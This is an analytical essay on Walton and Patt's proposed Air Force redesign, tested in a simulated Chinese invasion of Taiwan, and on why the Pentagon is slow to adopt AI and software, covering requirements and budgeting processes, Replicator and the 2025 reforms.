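Walton and Patt divide the Air Force into three parts. The Edge Force, the closest of the three to a hedge force, has mobile anti-ship launchers, surveillance balloons, ground teams that find targets, very long-range surface-to-air missiles, and drones that attack aircraft. It could fight without runways and would cost $27.2 billion over a decade. The Pulsed Force consists mainly of bombers that strike in bursts from safer bases. The Core Force has the fighters, tankers, transports and radar aircraft, and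 would still account for about 80 percent of operating and support costs. All three depend on "Resilient Airfields", which have aircraft shelters, protected fuel, runway repair teams and air defenses.

The simulation covers one week of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan around 2035. China opens with surprise attacks on the island and on American and allied bases. It has about 6,100 conventional missiles, can fly more than 1,000 aircraft in any six-hour period, and sends 532 ships. The United States has a week's warning and uses 40 airfields. China succeeds if it lands 322 shiploads, or about 74,000 soldiers, which would slightly outnumber the Taiwanese defenders in two sectors. Walton and Patt treat this threshold as a benchmark for comparing forces, not an estimate of what it would take to conquer the island.

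They compared the current plan with three alternatives. The enlarged force adds 482 aircraft, more weapons and better readiness. The redesigned force adds the Edge Force and the Resilient Airfields, along with weapons and readiness. The budget-neutral force has a smaller version of the redesign, paid for by cuts such as buying fewer F-35s.

| | Current plan | Enlarged | Redesigned | Budget-neutral |
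|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost over ten years | none | about $100 billion | about $100 billion | about none |
| Chinese landings, as a share of the threshold | 118% | 106% | 43% | 64% |
| US aircraft lost, as a share of inventory | 14% | 16% | 6% | 13% |
| Chinese aircraft lost, as a share of inventory | 1% | 1% | 22% | 9% |
| Average effects chains available | 715 | 896 | 2,631 | 1,148 |
| Airfields fighters can use at the end | 45% | 35% | 95% | 75% |

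The enlarged and redesigned forces cost only roughly the same. Each is listed at about $100 billion in the summary chart, but elsewhere Walton and Patt price the redesign at $75–100 billion, depending on whether the Army or the Air Force pays for some of the air defenses. The percentages also understate the American losses, because they include aircraft that stayed out of the campaign. Of the aircraft committed to it, the current force lost 57 percent, the enlarged force 59 percent and the redesigned force 25 percent.

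### What drives the result

The extra aircraft did little because they sat on the same exposed airfields. They attracted heavier attacks, and China destroyed 446 American aircraft on the ground, compared with 321 under the current plan and 105 under the redesign. They also needed more aerial refueling from the same number of tankers, so the share of refueling requests that the tankers could not meet rose from 20 to 49 percent.

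In the redesigned force, protected airfields let some bombers operate from bases closer to Taiwan, which raised their daily sortie rate from 62 to 88 percent. All the forces in the main comparison eventually destroyed the invasion fleet. The redesigned force destroyed the troop-carrying vessels in 42 hours, while the current force took 156 hours, by which time enough soldiers had landed.

The simulation tool, AVENTOR, includes chance, unlike the model in the 2020 wargames, and Walton and Patt averaged 1,000 runs for each main force. They added the main elements to the current force one at a time, which helps to show how much each contributed. The infrastructure, supplies and shelters at airfields reduced Chinese landings by far the most. The Edge Force had a bigger effect on how many aircraft each side lost. When Walton and Patt halved it within the redesigned force, landings rose by only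 about 1 percent, but the ratio of Chinese to American aircraft losses fell by 68 percent.

The Edge Force supplied many of the additional effects chains, so if the number of chains were what stopped the invasion, halving the Edge Force should have made much more difference to the landings than it did. Bombers, which are expensive multi-mission platforms, made over three-quarters of the Air Force's ship kills on average. The simulation is therefore fairly good evidence for concrete shelters and for basing bombers closer, but weaker evidence for optionality.

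Like the 2020 games, it also leaves out the opponent's psychology. An algorithm chose which airfields China attacked by weighing their value and defenses. Stronger defenses led it to make larger attacks on fewer bases, but it did not simulate a commander losing his nerve or misreading a feint. Walton and Patt created both the tool and the design it favored, and they say the tool isn't meant to predict the outcome of a war.

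*Flipping the Script* is also in some tension with Patt's earlier position. It judges forces by whether they deny China a landing, and its preferred force destroys a fleet of more than 500 ships within three days. That is close to the standard he and Clark criticized in 2023. The budget problem they identified then also reappears, because with 50 percent more ships China lands about 350 shiploads and defeats the redesigned force.

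### Objections and replies

In their chapter on counterarguments, Walton and Patt report simulating a larger fighter fleet with protected airfields, as advocates of crewed airpower might propose, and with some bombers based closer. This force still suffered "egregious losses". They also reject sidelining the fighters and relying on bombers and ground launchers. Without fighters and tankers, the bombers fly less often and suffer more losses, and Chinese aircraft can hunt down the launchers. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) likewise recommends combining existing aircraft and ships with cheaper, more expendable systems. Halem (2025) puts reallocating money ahead of dramatically expanding the budget, and the budget-neutral result gives that view some support.

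Walton and Patt answer the cultural objection that the Air Force operates aircraft, not trucks with missiles, by noting that it already operates intercontinental missiles and once had ground-launched cruise missiles. This is a good answer about precedent, but it won't settle who pays, since the Army and Marine Corps have their own anti-ship launchers.

Dependence on others is a harder problem. The 40 airfields include bases in Japan, South Korea, the Philippines, Australia, Palau and Micronesia. Because the scenario begins with Chinese attacks on allied as well as American targets, it largely avoids the question of whether those governments would join the war. China could instead attack only Taiwan, leaving them to decide whether to fight. The variations in the study's appendix change the numbers and quality of forces on both sides, but none removes an ally. Walton and Patt also expect defeat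 in a major war, whatever changes the Air Force makes, unless the Pentagon fixes shortages in fuel delivery and in ground-based air defense, most of which the Army provides.

Hesitation in Washington could have the same effect. The redesigned force wins if the United States holds a quarter of its aircraft in reserve and commits the Core Force early. If the United States holds back half and delays, China lands 387 shiploads and wins. Clark and Patt argued in 2023 that fear of escalation would make American leaders reluctant to carry out a denial campaign.

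China would also have years to adapt. Giving it 50 percent more missiles and launchers adds only ten shiploads to the landings. Improving its ships' missile defenses by 50 percent raises landings by 76 percent, to about 244 shiploads, which is still below the threshold. A larger Chinese fleet does defeat the Edge Force, but Walton and Patt reply that it would give more warning and that other services could help sink it. They also ask analysts to examine whether countermeasures could blunt the force. Drones might, because a force that survives by spreading out and hiding is less safe when the enemy can search everywhere. *Countering the Swarm* (2025) warns that massed Chinese drones could overwhelm dispersed American units, and FlightGlobal reported a similar concern from the Center for a New American Security in 2024.

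### Ambiguity and deterrence

The 2020 report warned that an enemy could mistake an unclear American posture for weakness or for preparation to attack. Hedge forces could make an enemy more likely to see weakness, because a few hundred hidden drones are less conspicuous than an aircraft carrier. Campaigning could make an enemy more likely to see preparation for an attack, since it consists of deliberately surprising a nervous opponent. In 2022 Clark and Patt accepted "a modest risk of escalation" but did not estimate it.

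*Flipping the Script* contains a partial answer. Walton and Patt want other countries to understand some of the ways the Air Force could fight and be unsure of the rest. They would also cut back bomber exercises in the near term to restore readiness, and explain the reasons privately to allies. That might reassure Tokyo, but Beijing would see fewer bombers flying without being told why. Their case for shelters is stronger. Unprotected aircraft crowded onto forward bases could tempt China to attack first, and hardened airfields reduce what it would gain by doing so, whether or not it interprets American intentions correctly.

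Uncertainty about the outcome may lead a leader who expects to win to delay, but it may encourage one who expects to lose. Walton and Patt note that Communist Party histories celebrate Chinese leaders, including Xi Jinping, for taking calculated risks that most outsiders would consider gambles. This is a problem for any theory that doubt produces caution. Ambiguity probably deters best when it concerns how the United States would fight rather than whether it would fight or could win.

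### What the Pentagon has adopted

The Pentagon has taken up several related ideas, not all of which came from Clark and Patt. The Air Force published its own three-part design, One Force, in 2024, and *Flipping the Script* builds on it. Early that year, Admiral Samuel Paparo proposed a "hellscape" of uncrewed systems in the Taiwan Strait, which Clark and Patt called similar to their hedge force. The Hoover Institution's *Revisiting the Hedge Strategy with Renewed Urgency* separately argues for large numbers of cheap uncrewed weapons. Clark and former Secretary of State Mike Pompeo wrote that the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, and the Pacific Fleet were already pursuing elements of a hedge force.

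Taiwan may end up owning much of any such force. Taipei Times (2026) reported that the Center for a New American Security has urged Taiwan to adopt a hellscape strategy of its own, and that Taiwan plans to buy more than 200,000 drones and 1,000 uncrewed boats. Weapons already on the island would not have to cross the Pacific under fire, and Taiwan could use them without a decision in Washington.

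The largest American test was Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap drones. A Hudson Institute event with Clark and Patt linked it to hedge forces. The Pentagon announced the program in August 2023 with a two-year timetable and a budget of $1 billion. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, predicted that it would meet that timetable at about 40 percent of the cost of one Arleigh Burke-class destroyer. Even after full delivery, the Pentagon would still have had to station the drones within reach of the strait, supply them and train units to use them against an invasion fleet.

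## Why the Pentagon is slow to adopt AI and software

The Replicator program had delivered hundreds of drones instead of the thousands planned by its August 2025 deadline, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper by a former Army aviation officer. Two officials who worked on the program told Steckler that procedure was a large part of the problem. Replicator had no budget line of its own, so it spent the services' money through their existing contracts. One office managed the Switchblade drone and another managed its munition.

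Patt and his co-authors have described this kind of failure since 2021. In their account, the Pentagon forecasts a need years ahead, fixes it in a requirement and budgets for a particular product, so officials can't easily adjust when the technology or the enemy changes.

### Requirements and budgets

Until August 2025, the Pentagon defined what its forces needed through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). A service documented a gap in its abilities, and a council of senior officers validated the document. A separate process, Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution (PPBE), determines what the Pentagon buys and how much, according to CNAS's *Make Good Choices, DoD* (2019). Validation under JCIDS therefore did not provide funding.

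Defense Secretary Robert McNamara introduced the Pentagon's budgeting process in 1961, adapting methods he had used at Ford, according to the Baroni Center's *PPBE Impact on Technology Transition*. The process follows a fixed calendar. Clark said in *Adaptation as Advantage in Modern Warfare*, a 2026 interview on the podcast From the Crow's Nest, that officials have to predict their needs three years before a budget takes effect. He thinks the process made sense in the Cold War, when a new weapon took twenty years to build and the checks prevented waste, but makes less sense when an opponent can buy similar sensors, radios and processors commercially.

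Long forecasts also encourage officials to ask for too much. Clark (2024) told a House committee that the Pentagon's assumptions lead to overly ambitious requirements, which programs then have little freedom to relax. In a conversation with Patt at Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, parodied such requirements by describing an airplane that has to land on water, sail for a while, shoot a missile and drive.

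Patt's main partner on this subject is Bill Greenwalt, a former deputy undersecretary of defense for industrial policy. In *Competing in Time*, they asked for the ability to start, stop and redirect development efforts more quickly, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's dated budget process too slow to beat China, new report says* (2021). In February 2025, they concluded in *Required to Fail* that the Pentagon should abolish JCIDS. They wanted more prototypes and experiments in its place, with direct input from combatant commanders, according to Defense News' *Burn it down* (2025).

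### One AI tool, from request to update

Suppose a unit in the western Pacific wants software that helps its patrol drones tell troop transports from merchant ships and decoys. Under the rules in force until 2025, its request would first have to become a validated requirement. Patt and Greenwalt found that this could take more than 800 days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. A service would then have to budget for the tool about three years ahead. If one step followed the other, the money would arrive more than five years after the request, which is a very long time in AI. The steps can overlap, though, and urgent requests can skip some of them.

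After a vendor has built the tool and testers have tried it, the tool needs a security approval called an Authorization to Operate. Bryon Kroger, a former Air Force intelligence officer, investigated a software failure in targeting operations and found that the replacement had been ready for a year but was still waiting for this approval. The replacement's requirements were eight years old, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Kroger now runs a software company, so he has a commercial interest in this criticism. Even approved software may go unused. Steckler reports that during the 2024 fighting with the Houthis in Yemen, a warship's captain put off installing an AI update because of uncertainty about using it in combat.

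Then the enemy changes its decoys. The engineers need images from the latest encounter, money that may already be budgeted for something else, and new approvals. In *The Quick and the Dead*, Clark and colleagues put the delays at weeks for classification reviews, months for moving funds and years for milestone approvals. Such delays do the most damage when a system needs updating, since the enemy may have needed only plywood and paint to make its change. But requirements and budgets account for only some of the delay, and testing, security approval and the captain's doubts would remain even if Congress rewrote the budget rules.

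### Software that keeps changing

The F-35 fighter runs on about eight million lines of code, while a 2020 Mercedes S-Class has more than 30 million, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon not prepared for software updates at the speed of war* (2022). Yet the Pentagon has struggled to make all of the fighter's code work. Weiss and Patt made this comparison in their 2022 report, *Software Defines Tactics*. They argue that officials should pay less attention to the specification and more to how a program produces its software, because every program will have to update its code and no manager can specify in advance how it should work with equipment that other offices control.

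They mainly recommend that each program office find or build a suitable "software factory", the tools and processes that create and deliver its code. They compare software delivery to logistics, where nobody expects one method to suit every cargo. A fighter's flight controls and a planning application on a laptop need different update schedules, security and testing. Program managers would therefore choose among buying a service, buying the source code and paying for an interface to someone else's system.

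The report is a handbook for officials working under existing rules, so it is the most immediately usable of Patt's texts. It implies that a capable manager can do a lot without new legislation. Patt (2024) addressed the subject before a House subcommittee in March 2024, in *Too Critical to Fail*. The same month he published *Compiling Advantage* with Ellen Lord, a former Pentagon acquisition chief. An extract from CNAS (2024) attributes the military's difficulties with software to "deeper structural and cultural barriers" as well as technical ones.

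### Starting from an operational problem

Cheap uncrewed vehicles raise a similar issue because they do only one or two jobs and have to work with other equipment. In *Unalone and Unafraid* (2023), Patt and Clark propose "mission integration", an idea they had developed with Walton in their 2021 Hudson report. The Pentagon usually designs a future system and then derives requirements for its parts. Under mission integration, a commander names a current problem, a team looks for a solution using existing equipment, and the force changes its tactics to suit. Patt knows the warehouse and factory robot business from his time at Vecna. He and Clark say warehouses and factories adopt robots fastest this way, by rearranging the work instead of waiting for a robot that can replace a person in the old arrangement.

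They would create an Innovation Office with broad funding, so that a successful experiment could move into production without waiting for a new budget line. Acquisition managers would join the experiments, and other managers would be responsible for the interfaces between vendors' software. The proposal sensibly keeps the services' traditional process for crewed ships and aircraft.

The Army's experience with drones gives this proposal some support. In Iraq in 2006, a task force called ODIN kept changing its equipment and methods, and an aviation brigade paired the task force's drones with Apache helicopters. Success rates rose from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent, according to the brigade's former commander, whom Steckler cites. From 2014 the Army paired Apaches with an older drone, the Shadow, and treated it as an extra sensor for the helicopter crews. The Shadow launched too slowly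 and couldn't fly in weather that Apaches could handle. Some units deployed without it, but the Army kept the pairing until 2025.

The Shadow was available equipment meant to fill a near-term gap, roughly what Patt and Clark recommend buying. But the Army failed to change its tactics or listen to the units, and a better requirements process would not necessarily have fixed either problem.

Patt, Clark and Nadia Schadlow, a former deputy national security adviser, extend the argument to munitions in *Ending Self-Imposed Scarcity*, where they favor weapons that commercial industry can mass-produce and modify.

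### Adaptation in contact

*The Quick and the Dead* (March 2026) shifts the emphasis of Patt's work away from faster decisions. Clark and colleagues argue that changing the whole force between engagements gives a more durable advantage. Engineers use data from contact with the enemy to alter software, tactics or equipment, and the force receives the tested changes before the enemy can respond. Unlike a brilliant decision, which helps the unit that made it, a better jamming technique can help every unit with the same jammer.

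Their model is the nineteenth-century railroad. Most major powers had railroads, but Prussia built the organization to move armies on them. The modern equivalent would be "digital rails": pipelines that carry battlefield data to engineers, simulations for testing changes, and secure channels that deliver updates within hours. Different missions would have separate loops with few shared services, so the slowest would not delay the others. Clark said the team had worked with DARPA on which technologies to fund and was working with the Pentagon on this infrastructure, so the authors are also advising their potential customer.

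Ukraine is the main case. Small teams kept changing the hulls, payloads and autonomy of their sea drones, using data from each attack, until Russia's fleet could no longer use the open Black Sea. On land, both sides change their jamming, communications, flight profiles and payloads over weeks instead of years. According to Steckler, Ukraine has also cut testing and approval for uncrewed systems from an average of one to two years before 2022 to as little as two weeks. That figure doesn't measure the full time between a Russian countermeasure and a Ukrainian response reaching soldiers.

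Clark and colleagues write that a force that adapts faster "can decisively defeat" one with better weapons. Ukraine's sea campaign fits that claim, but the land war doesn't. SCSP's *Adaptation War* (2025) found that both Ukraine and Russia had become faster at learning, and Clark attributes part of the stalemate to Russian adaptation. In JED's *FTCN Replay* (2026), he also said that the spread of technology makes decisive victories harder. If both sides adapt quickly, each probably has to keep adapting to stay in the war, but is less likely to win by doing so.

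The United States would also have less combat to learn from, because its forces rarely fight a major power, while Ukrainian engineers get results from the battlefield every day. Clark's answer is essentially campaigning, in which American forces learn from encounters short of war and use some of them to mislead China. China can do the same, and engineers who adapt to a bluff may make their equipment worse.

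### Other explanations

Steckler groups the obstacles to military AI into eight bottlenecks, using autonomous drones as a case study. The table lists Steckler's examples, and its last column adds answers that are not Steckler's.

| Bottleneck | Example | Would flexible requirements and budgets help? |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | The best detection models for onboard computers perform about 30% worse than laboratory versions | A little |
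| Culture | The Army kept the Shadow program after units had stopped relying on the drone | Partly |
| Bureaucracy | Two offices shared responsibility for Replicator's Switchblades | Yes |
| Politics | Congress repeatedly blocked the retirement of the Global Hawk drone | Partly |
| Industry | American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earths | A little |
| Testing | The Fire Scout helicopter drone flew in 2013 but was not ready for operations until 2019 | A little |
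| Integration | Replicator supplied drones without new doctrine for using them | Partly |
| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | No |

Fire Scout is the case that fits Patt's diagnosis least well, because the main delay came after the contract was awarded. The Navy received an urgent request in 2011, awarded a contract in 2012 and had an aircraft flying the next year, but development and safety assessments took another six years. After accidents and upgrades, the Navy decided in 2024 to retire the aircraft.

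Data is a problem too. In 2024 the manager of an Army AI project said the service's data was scattered, unlabeled and in "pretty tough shape" for training algorithms. A Navy official said warships save only a tiny share of the data they produce. Clark and colleagues' data pipelines would help if someone also paid people to label and maintain the data. Computing is scarce because secret work needs data centers cut off from commercial networks. The military is also short of people who understand the technology. The Army's AI scholars have had worse promotion results than the Army as a whole, which gives them a reason to leave.

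LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed, is better evidence for Patt's argument. Its maker, a firm with perhaps as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 through a program for fielding new technology quickly. The drone was used in combat less than a year later. Flexible funding helped a great deal, but the design was simple and Iran had already proved that it worked.

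Patt's co-authored work addresses testing, data and integration, so he and Steckler disagree mainly about how much these matter compared with requirements and budgets. Requirements and budgets account for much of the delay in adopting mature, inexpensive technology, but for less of the delay with autonomous weapons that have to identify targets by themselves, because those weapons don't yet work well enough.

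### The case for going slower

Rushed equipment can kill the people who use it. Steckler cites the M-16 rifles that failed marines in Vietnam and the untested body armor that the Army issued in the early 2000s. More recently, Replicator's Switchblade drones performed poorly in Ukraine because earlier trials had not prepared them for heavy jamming. Software that chooses targets needs more scrutiny than a cheap drone with a human pilot, whose failures Ukraine can tolerate. Yet in May 2025 the Pentagon cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74 percent.

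Clark agrees that testing is a bottleneck and wants much more of it done in simulation, with deployed units also recording data. This would speed up routine changes but help less with an unfamiliar enemy trick, because programmers can't simulate a trick they haven't thought of. Steckler also wants more digital testing, but with more testers, including people who try to fool the systems as an enemy would.

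Requirements also had a purpose. Steckler calls JCIDS slow but clarifying, and worries that without minimum standards companies won't know what to build. According to War on the Rocks' *Some Modest Proposals for Defense Department Requirements Reform*, combatant commanders serve for only a few years and tend to favor stopgaps over long-term needs, which is a serious objection to letting their problems drive spending. Patt and Clark respond by proposing to keep the older process for major platforms, but officials would then have to argue over what belongs in each category.

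Narrow budget lines also let Congress see what it is paying for. Clark and Patt (2021) proposed a trial of budgets organized by mission, with published measures of how spending served each mission. This could make oversight more useful if the Pentagon didn't choose only measures that made it look good.

Faster change may also make the military more dependent on vendors. On *From the Crow's Nest*, Clark was asked who would maintain constantly changing equipment. He suggested that contractors could own and operate much of the specialized equipment in each theater, while the general-purpose force would keep common training and supply.

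The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows the risk of relying on one provider. Anthropic would not allow its models to be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon insisted on all lawful uses. The Pentagon then moved to end Anthropic's contracts and designated the company a supply-chain risk. When Patt asked about this at the Hudson Institute event, Michael said the elected government, not a company, should set the limits. He admitted that relying on one provider had been a mistake, and said the department had moved at least two-thirds of the work elsewhere and would always keep two or three suppliers. The government-owned interfaces that Patt and Clark propose would make such switches easier, but each switch would still require more testing because a new model makes different mistakes.

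### What has changed since 2025

In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Feinberg abolished JCIDS. Their memo also created a reserve fund and a board to align requirements with money (Defense Daily, *DoD Axes JCIDS In New Memo Aimed At Accelerating Requirements Process*). The services now validate their own requirements, while the Joint Staff publishes a short annual list of key operational problems (Breaking Defense, 2025).

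This is close to what Patt and Greenwalt had proposed six months earlier, and Greenwalt praised the order. No source shows that their report caused it, and JCIDS had other critics. By their own count, at least ten earlier attempts to reform JCIDS had failed. It is also unclear how much Patt's work influenced budget reform. Clark and Patt called for a commission in February 2021, and Congress created one in its defense bill for fiscal 2022. Lofgren (2022) lists Patt and Greenwalt's work as one of several studies behind a growing consensus. Hale and Lord testified that the commission later found the budget process too slow. Lord is also Patt's co-author, so this agreement is not entirely independent.

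Congress put parts of two bills to streamline procurement, the House's SPEED Act and the Senate's FoRGED Act, into its fiscal 2026 defense law. The Pentagon has also given new portfolio acquisition executives control over groups of programs, with some freedom to move money among them. Steckler warns that central authority does not guarantee success. A single office has run the F-35 program since 2001, yet the program has had more than a decade of delays.

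The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force and relies on "pace-setting projects". One aims to cut the time it takes to write wartime orders from weeks to an hour. When Michael said at Hudson that the previous administration had no real AI strategy, Patt replied that he had printed out that strategy and read it. Michael said it had lacked an action plan, and pointed to GenAI.mil, which offers commercial chatbots to the whole department. GenAI.mil grew from 80,000 users in December 2025 to about 1.5 million by June. For office work, then, the main obstacles seem to have been unclear rules and poor access, which leaders could fix in months.

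AI's role in combat is harder to judge. Michael said the department was at a "very early" stage, that people draw up target lists independently of AI, and that AI mostly removes drudgery. But its role may be larger than that. According to an intelligence official cited by Steckler, computer vision raised targeting capacity from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude to Maven raised it to 5,000. Steckler adds that faster targeting in Iran has not brought strategic success.

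Patt also asked Michael whether the new process would create conflict between the services and the research office, which now looks for solutions to the Joint Staff's problems. Michael expected resistance and said the change would take years. He wants the services to share standard drone and missile bodies and customize them "on the edges", which should lower prices. This plan may conflict with Clark's wish for a different force in each theater, depending on how much customization the shared bodies allow.

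Greenwalt argues in Breaking Defense that flexible budgeting is the most important reform left. The Pacific unit's request for ship-recognition software would no longer spend 800 days in JCIDS, but it would still have to wait for the budget unless a portfolio executive had money to spare.
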